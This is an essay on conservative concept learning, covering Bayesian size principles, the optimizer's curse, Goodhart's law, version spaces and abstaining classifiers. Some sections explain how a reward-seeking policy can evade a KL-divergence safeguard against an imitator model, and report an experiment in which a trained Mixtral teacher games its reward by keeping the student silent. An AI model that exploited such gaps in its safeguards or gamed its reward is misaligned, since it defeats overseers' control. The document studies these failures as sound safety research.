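The size principle can also favour a small hypothesis that people don't have in mind. After 66 and 78, Tenenbaum's model gives "multiples of 6" a posterior of 0.53. There are 16 such numbers up to 100 and 50 even ones, so two examples favour the smaller set by a factor of nearly ten. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) say in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* that people mostly overlook the rule or find it less convincing. They trained a neural network to imitate the Bayesian model and then adjusted it on people's answers. On new example sets, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, against 0.66 for the original model. Refitting the prior weight of every hypothesis to people's answers raised the Bayesian model's correlation only to 0.67. It reached 0.78 when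 each hypothesis could also have its own arbitrary pattern of likelihoods, which suggests that the model's errors came more from what the hypotheses predicted than from how much weight they had.

### Which sampling assumption people make

Tenenbaum's participants knew that the examples were random members of the concept, so the instructions gave them strong sampling. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, examined what people assume when nobody tells them. They allowed for a mixture, in which a learner treats each example as a deliberate draw from the concept with probability θ and as uninformative about size otherwise:

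$$P(x \mid h) = (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{N} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|h|} \quad \text{if } h \text{ contains } x$$

Here *N* is the number of possible items. Weak sampling is θ = 0 and strong sampling is θ = 1. To justify values in between, Navarro and colleagues describe someone learning how strong beer is. The first two beers are Victoria Bitter, and the next two are other Australian beers of about the same strength. Four independent draws would be good evidence that all beer contains between 4% and 5% alcohol. But the second Victoria Bitter adds no information to the first, and a sensible drinker would not be shocked by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

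In the first experiment, 22 students saw a few temperatures at which a bacterium survives, or similar data on soil and foraging animals, and judged other values. More examples within the same range should make people less willing to generalize beyond it, unless they assume weak sampling. The average judgement outside the range fell by only 2.3 percentage points at each step. Most people's answers fitted a mixture of weak and strong sampling, usually closer to weak, though individuals varied widely. In a second experiment with 20 people, some read that a local guide had handed them delicious fruit and others that they had gathered it themselves, more or less at random, but the story made no measurable difference.

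Even a small θ greatly lowers the probability of an input as remote as 97. With θ at 0.2, the four positive numbers reduce it from 0.8 to about 0.10. Navarro and colleagues point out that, given enough examples, every θ above zero leads to the same concept. Weak sampling (θ = 0) is the exception because the size of a hypothesis has no effect there.

People respond more clearly when they can see who chose the examples. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated a 2007 experiment by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum in which everyone ended up with three labelled objects of the same narrow kind. In one condition a teacher who knew the word picked the objects, and in the other the learners picked two of them and were told they were right. People generalised more narrowly from the teacher's choices. The difference was in the same direction in all five repetitions,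 but statistically significant in only two. Combined with the original results, the repetitions gave an effect of 0.53 standard deviations, about a third of what the original study found in adults. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, also found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit, but not consistently.

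### Which assumption fits a trained classifier

Ordinary classifier training corresponds to weak sampling, because the errors that it minimises concern only the labels:

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, h)$$

where *x_i* is an input and *y_i* its label. The sum rewards a hypothesis for predicting the labels of the inputs it receives and gives no credit for predicting which inputs they would be. All five number hypotheses score a perfect zero on the seven labels, so averaging them leaves 97 at 0.8.

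*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compared the two kinds of model on an invented language of four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order, always correctly, and 6 times in another, always incorrectly. It never appeared in the third order, which was usually correct for other verbs. A generative model, which learns a probability distribution over correct sentences, treated the absence as evidence and classified the missing combination as ungrammatical. Logistic regression, which learns only to predict the labels, got no information from the absence. Most of its training sentences with that verb were correct, as were most with that word order, so it classified the combination as grammatical.

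How people learned affected whether they accepted or rejected the missing combination. Hsu and Griffiths gave 22 participants the same sentences and the same information about which were correct. Some heard an adult who always spoke correctly and a child who never did, and they tended to reject the missing combination. Others guessed whether each sentence was correct and received feedback, much as a classifier does in training, and they tended to accept it.

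Additional examples can have opposite effects in the two settings. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) explain in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that standard models of generalisation from a single category generalise more narrowly as examples accumulate, whereas standard models of sorting items between categories become more likely to assign a new item to a category that has many examples. A burrito classifier with a "not a burrito" class sorts items between categories.

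Weak sampling is often the right assumption. If someone photographs whatever leaves a kitchen and then labels the pictures, a thousand wholesome burritos are evidence that the kitchen doesn't poison its food, but not about whether a poisoned burrito would count as a burrito. But designers often collect positive examples on purpose. If someone goes out to find five burritos, the standard training sum ignores the fact that they were chosen because they are burritos. A designer can account for this by making each hypothesis also predict which inputs appear among the positives. If the designer chose the negatives on purpose too, those negatives slightly favour broad hypotheses, because a broad concept leaves fewer negatives to choose from. In the number example, including this effect raises the probability for 97 from 1.3% to about 3%.

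Even then, the strong sampling assumption is seldom exactly true. The five burritos probably came from a few shops, and a random sample of everything people would accept as a burrito would be more varied. A learner that ignores this will exclude poison, but if all five burritos contained rice, it will also lean towards excluding burritos without rice. For a system that makes food, wrongly excluding some burritos is better than wrongly including something poisonous.

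The size principle also helps least with rare dangers, because its effect depends on how much of the broad concept the narrower rule excludes. Suppose half of what the broad burrito rule covers is poisonous, so the narrow rule covers half as much. Five wholesome burritos then lower the probability that a poisoned one counts as a burrito from 0.8 to 0.11, and nine lower it below 0.01. If only 1% of what the broad rule covers is poisonous, five burritos lower the probability only to 0.79, and it takes about 600 to bring it below 0.01.

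## Searching for the input the mixture likes best

When poison is rare, five wholesome burritos still leave the mixture giving a poisoned one a 79% chance of counting as a burrito. A search for the highest score avoids the poisoned one as long as some wholesome burrito scores higher, which is what Christiano's proposal relies on. Spelled out, the argument for the proposal has three premises:

1. The mixture's probabilities are calibrated, so about 90% of the objects to which it gives 90% really are burritos.
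2. The true rule is among the hypotheses and has some weight.
3. An object's score is the probability that it is a burrito, and not a measure of how strongly it resembles one.

Let *x\** be the object with the highest score. The search finds it using only the data and the hypotheses, so finding it adds no new evidence about the true rule, and

$$P(x^* \text{ is a burrito} \mid D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,h(x^*) = \max_x \sum_h P(h \mid D)\,h(x)$$

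If the winning object scores 0.98, it is a burrito with probability 0.98, however many candidates the search went through. This probability is a frequency across many tasks, each with its own true rule, so in a thousand tasks where the winner scored 0.98, about twenty winners would be bad. Within a single task the rule is fixed. If that rule gives a definite yes or no, a system that makes the same object a thousand times is right every time or wrong every time.

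### The optimizer's curse

Picking a maximum usually adds error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by that much on average. With thirty options the average shortfall is about 2, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

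*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let μ be an option's true value and *v* its estimate. Let *k* be the option with the highest estimate and *m* the one that is really best. Then

$$\mu_k - v_k \;\le\; \mu_k - v_m \;\le\; \mu_m - v_m$$

The first step holds because *k* has the highest estimate, and the second because *m* has the highest true value. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the left-hand side therefore averages zero or less.

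The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse concerns the forecast. The chosen option may be worse than it looked and still be the best one available. But when some estimates are more reliable than others, taking them at face value can also lead to a worse choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is labeled 50, and that label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by about 20 coins either way, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually held 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 was the better choice.

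Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior over the true values, update it on the estimates, and choose the option with the highest posterior average. Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, recounts a drug-testing example in which the true effects of a set of compounds have mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurements have an error variance of 4. The posterior average for each compound is then a fifth of its measurement. If the best-looking compound measures 5, its expected effect is 1, however many compounds it was compared with. Yekutieli quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's explanation that a posterior already takes account of all the data, so it doesn't matter that the data determined which compound was singled out.

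The Bayesian correction is cautious because it lowers the estimate for an option that looks impressive but has little evidence behind it, and barely changes the estimate for a well-tested one. A Bayesian mixture's scores are already posterior averages, so maximising them avoids the optimiser's curse if the prior is right.

The curse returns when the prior is wrong. Suppose the person testing the compounds assumes that the true effects have a variance of 16, when the variance is actually 1. The posterior average for the compound that measured 5 is then 4 instead of 1. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats this as the usual case, since people who know little tend to choose priors that are too wide.

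The correction can also be too strong, if the prior makes large effects too rare. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) simulated choosing winners from thousands of online experiments. With the correct prior, the Bayesian estimates for the winners were right on average. When large effects were much more common than the prior allowed, a standard Bayesian correction did worse than no correction. They also compared methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated. The average error was 0.00128 with no correction, 0.00112 with the standard one, and 0.00101 with a version that shrinks extreme results less.

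An imperfect prior can therefore still be useful, but Meta could estimate its prior from a long record of similar experiments, which a system searching for unusual burritos lacks. The 2023 *AISC team report*, by participants in the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues more generally that the best-looking actions are usually ones whose true value designers have little data about, so the system has to rely heavily on its prior to judge them.

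### How much weight the cautious hypothesis needs

Yudkowsky's fresh and stale burritos show what this means for the search. Under hypothesis A, fresher is always better. It gives the freshest burrito seen so far a probability of 0.95 and an impossibly fresh object a probability of 1. Under hypothesis B, a burrito can be too fresh, and the probabilities are 1 and 0. If B has weight *w*, the mixture's scores are:

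$$\text{familiar: } 0.95(1-w) + w \qquad\qquad \text{extreme: } 1-w$$

The familiar burrito wins if *w* is more than 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. B can be outweighed nearly twenty to one and still decide the outcome, because going to the extreme gains only 0.05 under A and loses 1 under B. In general, if moving to the extreme gains *g* under A and loses *L* under B, the search stays with the familiar object when

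$$w > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

B therefore needs less weight when A is confident about ordinary burritos. If A is the logistic classifier described earlier, it gives a burrito with a freshness of 8, the top of the familiar range, a probability of 99.75%, and B needs only 0.25% of the weight. Heavy regularisation flattens A's curve, which lowers the probability at 8 to 82% and raises the weight B needs to 15%. Making a single hypothesis less confident near the data can thus make the search more likely to move away from the data.

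This calculation compares only two objects, but a real search can stop somewhere between them. Suppose that A has the flatter curve and that 10% of the weight is spread over many versions of B, with upper limits on freshness spaced evenly from 8 to 18. The mixture gives 0.84 at a freshness of 8, its maximum of 0.93 at 12.5, and 0.90 at 100. The object at 12.5 is more than 50% fresher than anything in the data, and 45% of the versions of B reject it. If A has the original, steeper curve, the maximum stays at 8.

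If the learner never considered B, which was Yudkowsky's worry, *w* is zero and nothing stops the search from going to the extreme. More burritos of ordinary freshness can't add B, but they can make A's predictions about such burritos more confident, which leaves less to gain at the extreme.

### Scores without a ceiling

A hypothesis with 1% of the weight can change an object's average probability by at most one percentage point, but it can change an average score by any amount if scores have no upper limit. Suppose an ordinary burrito scores 10 points under every hypothesis, while an odd object scores 0 under hypotheses with 99% of the weight and a million under the one with the remaining 1%. The burrito averages 10 points and the odd object 10,000, so the search returns the odd object because of a hypothesis that is probably false.

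The third premise matters here because scoring objects by probability, as Christiano proposed, limits how much any one hypothesis can contribute. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a related result about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Whether the law holds depends on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. When such errors are fairly common, pushing the measure up can harm the goal. Scoring by probability avoids them because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

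Scores without a floor have the reverse effect. If a hypothesis with 1% of the weight gives poisoned burritos minus a million points, a poisoned burrito averages at most about minus 10,000, and the search avoids it. But a foolish hypothesis with the same weight that gives minus a million to anything containing beans would make the search avoid beans too.

### An error that most hypotheses share

Yudkowsky's other example, an object whose appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito, is harder to answer by adding hypotheses. Some hypotheses are about food, and others are about what people would call a burrito. People occasionally hesitate over a real burrito, so suppose the hypotheses about people give an ordinary burrito 0.97 and the persuasive object 1, while the hypotheses about food give the burrito 1 and the object 0. By the formula above, the search returns the ordinary burrito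 only if the food hypotheses have more than 2.9% of the weight.

One mistaken label, like the scarf labelled as a strawberry, could reduce the weight of the food hypotheses that much. Suppose they start with 5% of the weight and assign the mistaken label a 1% chance, while the hypotheses about people assign it a 50% chance. Bayes' rule then cuts the weight of the food hypotheses to 0.1%, and the search now returns the persuasive object. Dividing the rest of the weight among a thousand different models of human judgement doesn't change that result if every one of them gives the object a high score.

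The probabilities may be perfectly calibrated, the true rule for how people apply labels may be among the hypotheses, and people may really label the object "burrito". If all three premises hold, the conclusion is correct about the object's label, but it doesn't establish that the object is food.

An independent check would help. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that choosing with one set of unbiased estimates and forecasting with a second, independent set removes the average disappointment. A second classifier trained on labels from the same people isn't independent, because it can learn the same weakness. A chemical test for toxins would be much closer to independent.

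### The debate over Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted into types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The optimizer's curse is a regressional failure. The impossibly fresh burrito is an extremal failure, in which a measure that works in ordinary cases fails at the extremes. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski used these types to ask whether a system can escape the law by weighing many possible goals instead of pursuing one. He also withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes the regressional type. He was writing about utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are, but most of his arguments also apply to rules about burritos.

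Demski's initial intuition was that if a roughly right goal becomes dangerous when a system pursues it hard enough, so does an average of many such goals, because the average is also only roughly right. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he saw that as a difference of degree.

His next argument concerns calibration. If the truth isn't among a Bayesian learner's hypotheses, its estimates can be consistently too high and stay that way as evidence comes in. Suppose options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A learner built to stay calibrated would lower those estimates, and its top choices might then have estimates of 0.989. But it can do this only after seeing plenty of such cases, so calibration helps little with extremes it has rarely or never encountered.

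Demski also questioned whether it is enough for the true goal to have a reasonable weight. He calculated that, in the worst case, the system may completely sacrifice a goal with less than half the weight to satisfy the others. The freshness formula gives the same threshold. If the other hypotheses score the familiar object at 0 and the extreme one at 1, *g* and *L* are both 1, and *w* has to exceed one half.

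He thought the problem would be less severe than this in practice, because goals that have gained weight by fitting the same evidence should overlap a good deal. The burrito problem partly supports him. Any hypothesis that fits the examples gives similar burritos a high probability, so *g* is small. In a later comment, Demski said that a system may look for strange plans unless some familiar plan already achieves the maximum. An ordinary burrito that scores 1 under nearly every hypothesis comes very close to the maximum, but "make the world as good as possible" has no maximum that is easy to reach. Christiano's proposal therefore looks more promising for burritos than for the goals Demski was discussing.

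Stuart Armstrong, whose claims had prompted the post, accepted that the true goal has to be among the hypotheses. He planned to define the right goal as the output of a specified procedure for working out a person's preferences, which puts it in the set by definition if the set is large enough. He disputed the figure of one half, which he thought assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If losing one important thing is disastrous under the true goal, that loss can outweigh moderate gains under the others. This requires *L* to be much larger than 1 in the formula, so the approach works only if the designer has built such steep losses into the scores. Demski agreed that some further assumption is necessary but wasn't sure it should be about resources.

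David Manheim agreed with Demski about the regressional and extremal types, but argued that mixtures help with a third type, called causal, in which a system raises something that merely accompanies the goal. His example was a system that treats endorphins as all that people want, and so fills the universe with drugged rats. He argued that if half the weight goes to a different account of happiness, real satisfaction should score higher than the drugged rats, because it also produces endorphins.

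Demski answered with the example of a system that assigns equal probability to its goal being paperclips or staples. An object that serves as both might need more material than either one alone. If it needs more than twice as much, the system gets a higher expected score by making only paperclips or only staples. Whether Demski's objection holds depends on whether a single object can score well under each hypothesis without using much material, as an ordinary burrito usually does.

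Another commenter thought that an uncertain system would ask its overseer about any plan that was bad under even one plausible hypothesis, because the answer would be so valuable. Demski replied that asking has downsides, and that the system may eventually be left with hypotheses that no available evidence can distinguish. It would then maximise the mixture of those hypotheses, and could choose a plan that is bad under some of them because the others outweigh them.

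The same commenter observed that the set doesn't have to contain the true goal, as long as every plan the true goal would rule out is also ruled out by some hypothesis in the set. This condition is weaker than realisability, but no single hypothesis can rule out a plan when the scores are averaged. Demski mentioned the alternative of raising each score to the power of its hypothesis's weight and multiplying the results. A score of zero from any hypothesis would then make the product zero. He expected this method to have problems of its own.

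### A Bayesian imitator in a new situation

A formal result from 2024 shows how a search can exploit the open-mindedness of a Bayesian mixture. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study a common safeguard for language models. Developers first train a model to predict human text. They then train it further to earn a reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

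$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the new model takes action *a*, and β(*a*) is the probability that the original does. The divergence is large if the new model often does things that the original almost never does, and infinite if it does anything that the original never does.

This would be a strong safeguard if the original model were a trustworthy person, but the model only predicts what such a person would do. A Bayesian imitator averages many hypotheses about the person, and in an unfamiliar situation it must assign some probability to actions the person would never take, because the data don't exclude them. Suppose the person never presses a certain button and the imitator assigns pressing it a probability of one in a thousand. A new model that presses it one time in a thousand then has zero divergence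 from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

Theorem 1 says how little the safeguard may cost to evade. The imitator, ξ, considers every hypothesis that a computer can run and gives each a prior of 2 to the power of minus the length of its program in bits. *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something. *E* is an event that has never happened before and happens now, *U* is the reward function, and *v* is any expected reward below the highest achievable. Then there is a policy π whose expected reward exceeds *v* and for which, measured in bits,

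$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(\text{history})\big)$$

The constant *d* is small and covers the code that combines the pieces. The last term is the length of a program that outputs a single number, the target reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far.

The proof builds a twin for every hypothesis about the person. The twin behaves exactly like the original until *E* happens, and from then on it pursues reward. Its program is longer only by Δ, the length of the instructions for recognising *E*, computing the reward and searching for a good policy. The twin's prior is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.

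Since *E* has never happened, the two have made identical predictions, and past data has not changed their relative weights. Together the twins hold roughly 2^(−Δ) or more of the imitator's weight, so the imitator gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least that much probability. A policy that adopts this behaviour therefore has a divergence of at most Δ bits. If Δ is 20, the twins' share may be only one in a million, yet the policy's total divergence stays within 20 bits however long it pursues reward.

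More training data hardly helps. The bound doesn't depend on the number of human actions the imitator has seen, and data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a particular time step counts as such an event, and some very distant steps have short descriptions, such as "step 10^100".

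They also show that another common measure, total variation distance, is worse. When it sets the limit, only the actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect.

The theorem matters most if very high reward is dangerous, as Cohen and colleagues assume. It proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. It also doesn't refute Christiano's proposal. A search for the mixture's highest score wouldn't select behaviour with a one-in-a-million share of the mixture. Such behaviour becomes dangerous when the system searches for something else, such as reward or a cheap burrito, and uses the mixture only to exclude what is too improbable. Cohen and colleagues suggest using a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

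### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from 2023 that is weak by current standards. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second program rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Further training then adjusted the teacher to increase its reward, with a fixed limit on its total divergence from the original Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

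The limit was 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Ten nats are enough to guarantee an outcome that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues did three runs with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, one of which they discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

The trained teachers tended to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges are so short that many fit into one conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher used much of its allowance early to establish the silence, and continuing it then took very little. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the teacher did not have enough to do this and only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

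GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations, and usually favoured the teacher with less training for reward:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limit on total divergence, empty replies stayed about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A limit on the average divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because once a teacher has switched to silence, staying silent adds little divergence. Cohen and colleagues also doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they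 are right, the trained teachers had moved further from human behaviour than a divergence of 10 nats suggests.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can make a simple behaviour routine even when an imitator assigns it a low probability. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian mixture and the teacher could change its behaviour without anything unprecedented happening first. Also, the dangerous behaviour in the theorem is simple because "maximise the reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and the training were too weak to show the full effect.

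Cohen and colleagues published the work at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested penalising departures at several scales, since a conversation can look normal token by token and still have a very odd summary. The commenter thought a penalty for departing from the real human policy would do this automatically, but developers only have a model of that policy.

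## Requiring every hypothesis to agree

When a learner averages its hypotheses, a heavy one can outvote a light one, even if the light one is about poison. In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that trying to fit all the hypotheses well might be a way of being conservative. One way to make this exact is to score an object by the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \min_h h(x)$$

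When an object's score is the lowest that any hypothesis gives it, the weights don't matter. An object that one hypothesis rejects outright scores 0, whether that hypothesis has 2% of the weight or 90%. In the freshness example where the average peaked at 12.5, the minimum peaks at 8, the last point that every version of "a burrito can be too fresh" accepts.

The minimum also gives a stronger guarantee. If the true rule *h\** is among the hypotheses, the probability it gives to an object can't be lower than the object's score. An average guarantees less. If the true rule has weight *w* and the object's average is 1 − ε, all that follows is

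$$h^*(x) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{w}$$

If the true rule has half the weight, an average of 0.98 means that the rule gives the object at least 0.96. If the rule has 2% of the weight, it may give the object 0.

As one of Demski's commenters pointed out, the true rule doesn't have to be in the set if the other hypotheses together reject everything it would reject. Suppose one hypothesis excludes botulinum toxin, another ricin and another iodine-131, each with 1% of the weight, and the rest accept anything that looks like a burrito. A burrito containing ricin then has an average score of 0.99 but a minimum score of 0.

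### Version spaces and the unanimity rule

The idea is simplest when every hypothesis answers yes or no. The version space, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced in 1977, is the set of hypotheses that agree with all the training labels:

$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every labelled example } (x_i, y_i)\}$$

Here *H* is the set of all hypotheses the learner considers. The unanimity rule gives an input a label only if every hypothesis in *V* gives it that label, and otherwise abstains. If the true rule is in *H* and the labels are correct, the unanimity rule never makes a mistake:

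1. The true rule agrees with every label, so it is in *V*.
2. If every hypothesis in *V* gives an input the same label, the true rule gives it that label too, so the label is correct.

The proof assumes nothing about where the input comes from, so it holds for a familiar burrito, one that an adversary designed, and one that a search picked from a billion candidates.

The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* uses the example of learning which days Aldo enjoys his water sport. Six attributes, such as sky and wind, distinguish 96 kinds of day, and the learner considers 973 rules that each require certain values and ignore the other attributes. Six rules fit all four labelled days and make up the version space. All six accept a sunny, warm day with strong wind, even if the combination of its other attributes is new, and all six reject a cold, rainy day with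 light wind. The learner abstains on a sunny, warm day with light wind because the rules split three to three.

Instead of checking every rule, a program can keep only the most specific and the most general ones, a method Yudkowsky describes in *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*. Every rule accepts an input exactly when all the most specific ones do. Aldo's case has only one most specific rule, so requiring every rule to agree is the same as using the narrowest rule that fits the data. This is close to the conservative concept on Arbital.

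The guarantee depends heavily on what is in *H*. In the freshness example, the good burritos score between 6 and 8. If the hypotheses all have the form "anything fresher than *t*", they all accept a burrito with a freshness of 100, which is wrong if a burrito can be too fresh. If the hypotheses are ranges with an upper and a lower limit, they all accept anything between 6 and 8 but disagree about 100, so the learner abstains.

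### Learning by saying "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) developed a framework, called KWIK learning, for learners that have to be right whenever they answer. An adversary chooses the true rule from *H* and then chooses the inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either gives an answer, or says "I don't know" and sees the correct label. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner is allowed a small probability of failure, and there has to be a limit on how many times it says "I don't know".

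Their enumeration algorithm is the unanimity rule with these labels added. The learner answers if all the hypotheses in the version space agree. If they disagree, it asks for the label and removes every hypothesis that predicted a different one. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

Suppose that, of the five number rules that fit 3, 5, 13 and 19, the true one is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". If the first new input is 7, the learner asks, because "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" excludes it and the other four rules include it. The answer is yes, which removes "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". If 97 comes next, the learner asks again, and the answer is no, which removes "odd numbers" and "primes". If 9 comes after that, the answer is yes, which removes "primes from 3 to 19". Only the true rule is left, so the learner never has to ask again.

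The limit is useful when there are far fewer hypotheses than inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to choose the instigator and the peacemaker, so the learner can predict every fight after at most 89 questions.

When a rule requires several of *n* yes-or-no properties at once, the number of times a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" grows like 2^(*n*/2). A learner that answers "no" whenever it is unsure, and sees the label after each mistake, makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes. This second learner may suit a burrito maker better, since it errs only by rejecting good burritos.

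A commenter on Arbital expected machine-learning researchers to treat conservative concepts as KWIK learning until someone made a more concrete proposal. KWIK lets an adversary choose any inputs in any order, so Turner was wrong to object in *Ambiguity Detection* that it assumes the data are independent draws from a single distribution. His sounder objection was that nobody had efficient KWIK algorithms for hypotheses as complex as neural networks.

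### How often the learner can answer

A rule that always abstains also makes no errors, so a zero error rate is worth little unless the rule has some coverage (the share of inputs it answers). *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no rule guaranteed to make no errors can have higher coverage than one that requires unanimity. If two hypotheses that fit the training data disagree about an input, either could be true, so any answer risks a mistake.

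They also prove how much coverage to expect with a finite set of hypotheses. After *m* random examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|H| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the learner is guaranteed to answer at least 93% of the time. With 2,000 hypotheses, the guarantee falls to 86%. In ordinary learning theory, by contrast, error limits grow only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that requiring unanimity can make the learner abstain this often. In their example, each hypothesis accepts a single, different item. A negative example then removes only one hypothesis, so the learner has to see many of the items before it can answer for most of the others.

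With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener place positive and negative examples on two arcs that bulge towards each other and use as hypotheses all the straight lines that could separate them. The region where every line classifies points as positive has straight edges between training points. A new point on the arc almost always lies slightly outside this region, so the learner abstains on practically every new input, however many examples it has trained on. If the inputs instead form a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the learner is guaranteed good coverage once it has enough data.

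These results measure coverage only on inputs like the training data. The zero error rate also holds for a poisoned burrito, but the learner could abstain on every unfamiliar burrito and still meet the coverage guarantee.

For straight-line boundaries, unanimity is easy to check. The program adds the new input to the data with a positive label and tests whether some line still separates the classes, then does the same with a negative label. If both tests succeed, the hypotheses disagree. In *Unanimous Voting using Support Vector Machines*, Smirnov, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Nalbantov applied this idea to seven standard datasets, several of them medical, using curved boundaries as well as straight ones. Their classifier answered between 41% and 85% of the cases and made no errors on those. Ordinary support vector machines, which always answer, were right 73% to 94% of the time. These results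 are somewhat optimistic, because Smirnov and colleagues chose the settings that let the classifier answer the most cases, and they made that choice on the same cases they used for testing.

### A parser that checks two hypotheses

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) uses unanimity to translate questions into database queries. Each hypothesis maps words to the query terms they contribute. A training example pairs a whole phrase with a whole query and doesn't show which word produced which term, so infinitely many hypotheses may fit the training data.

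The learner can still be certain about some new phrases. If it has seen "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it can work out "area of Ohio" by subtracting the second phrase from the first and adding the third. All consistent hypotheses must give the same result, even if they disagree about what "of" contributes. In a simplified version of the problem where contributions can be any real numbers, all the hypotheses agree on exactly those phrases that the learner can build by adding and subtracting examples.

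A program can check whether infinitely many hypotheses agree by comparing only two, if it picks them randomly enough. When the hypotheses that fit the training data disagree about a phrase, two random ones agree on it with probability zero. Khani and colleagues tested this method on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The method made no errors and produced full queries for 59% of the test questions. The best conventional system at the time was right on 91.1%, though the comparison isn't exact because that system used more hand-designed features.

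The hypotheses in this experiment were too simple to describe real language, so the proof didn't apply, yet the method still made no errors. That is encouraging, but the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions. In a separate test on artificial data, Khani and colleagues chose the least favourable inputs possible. The true rule was among the hypotheses in that test, and these inputs only made the parser abstain more often.

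### Arbitrary test inputs

Another approach gives up perfect accuracy to avoid needless abstention. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) assume that the learner receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. An adversary who knows the trained classifier may have chosen any of these inputs.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share ε of the test inputs. The true rule is one of the candidates for the second classifier, so when the search stops, the first classifier can be wrong on at most that share. Rejectron never rejects a training example,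 so it rarely rejects new inputs of the same kind.

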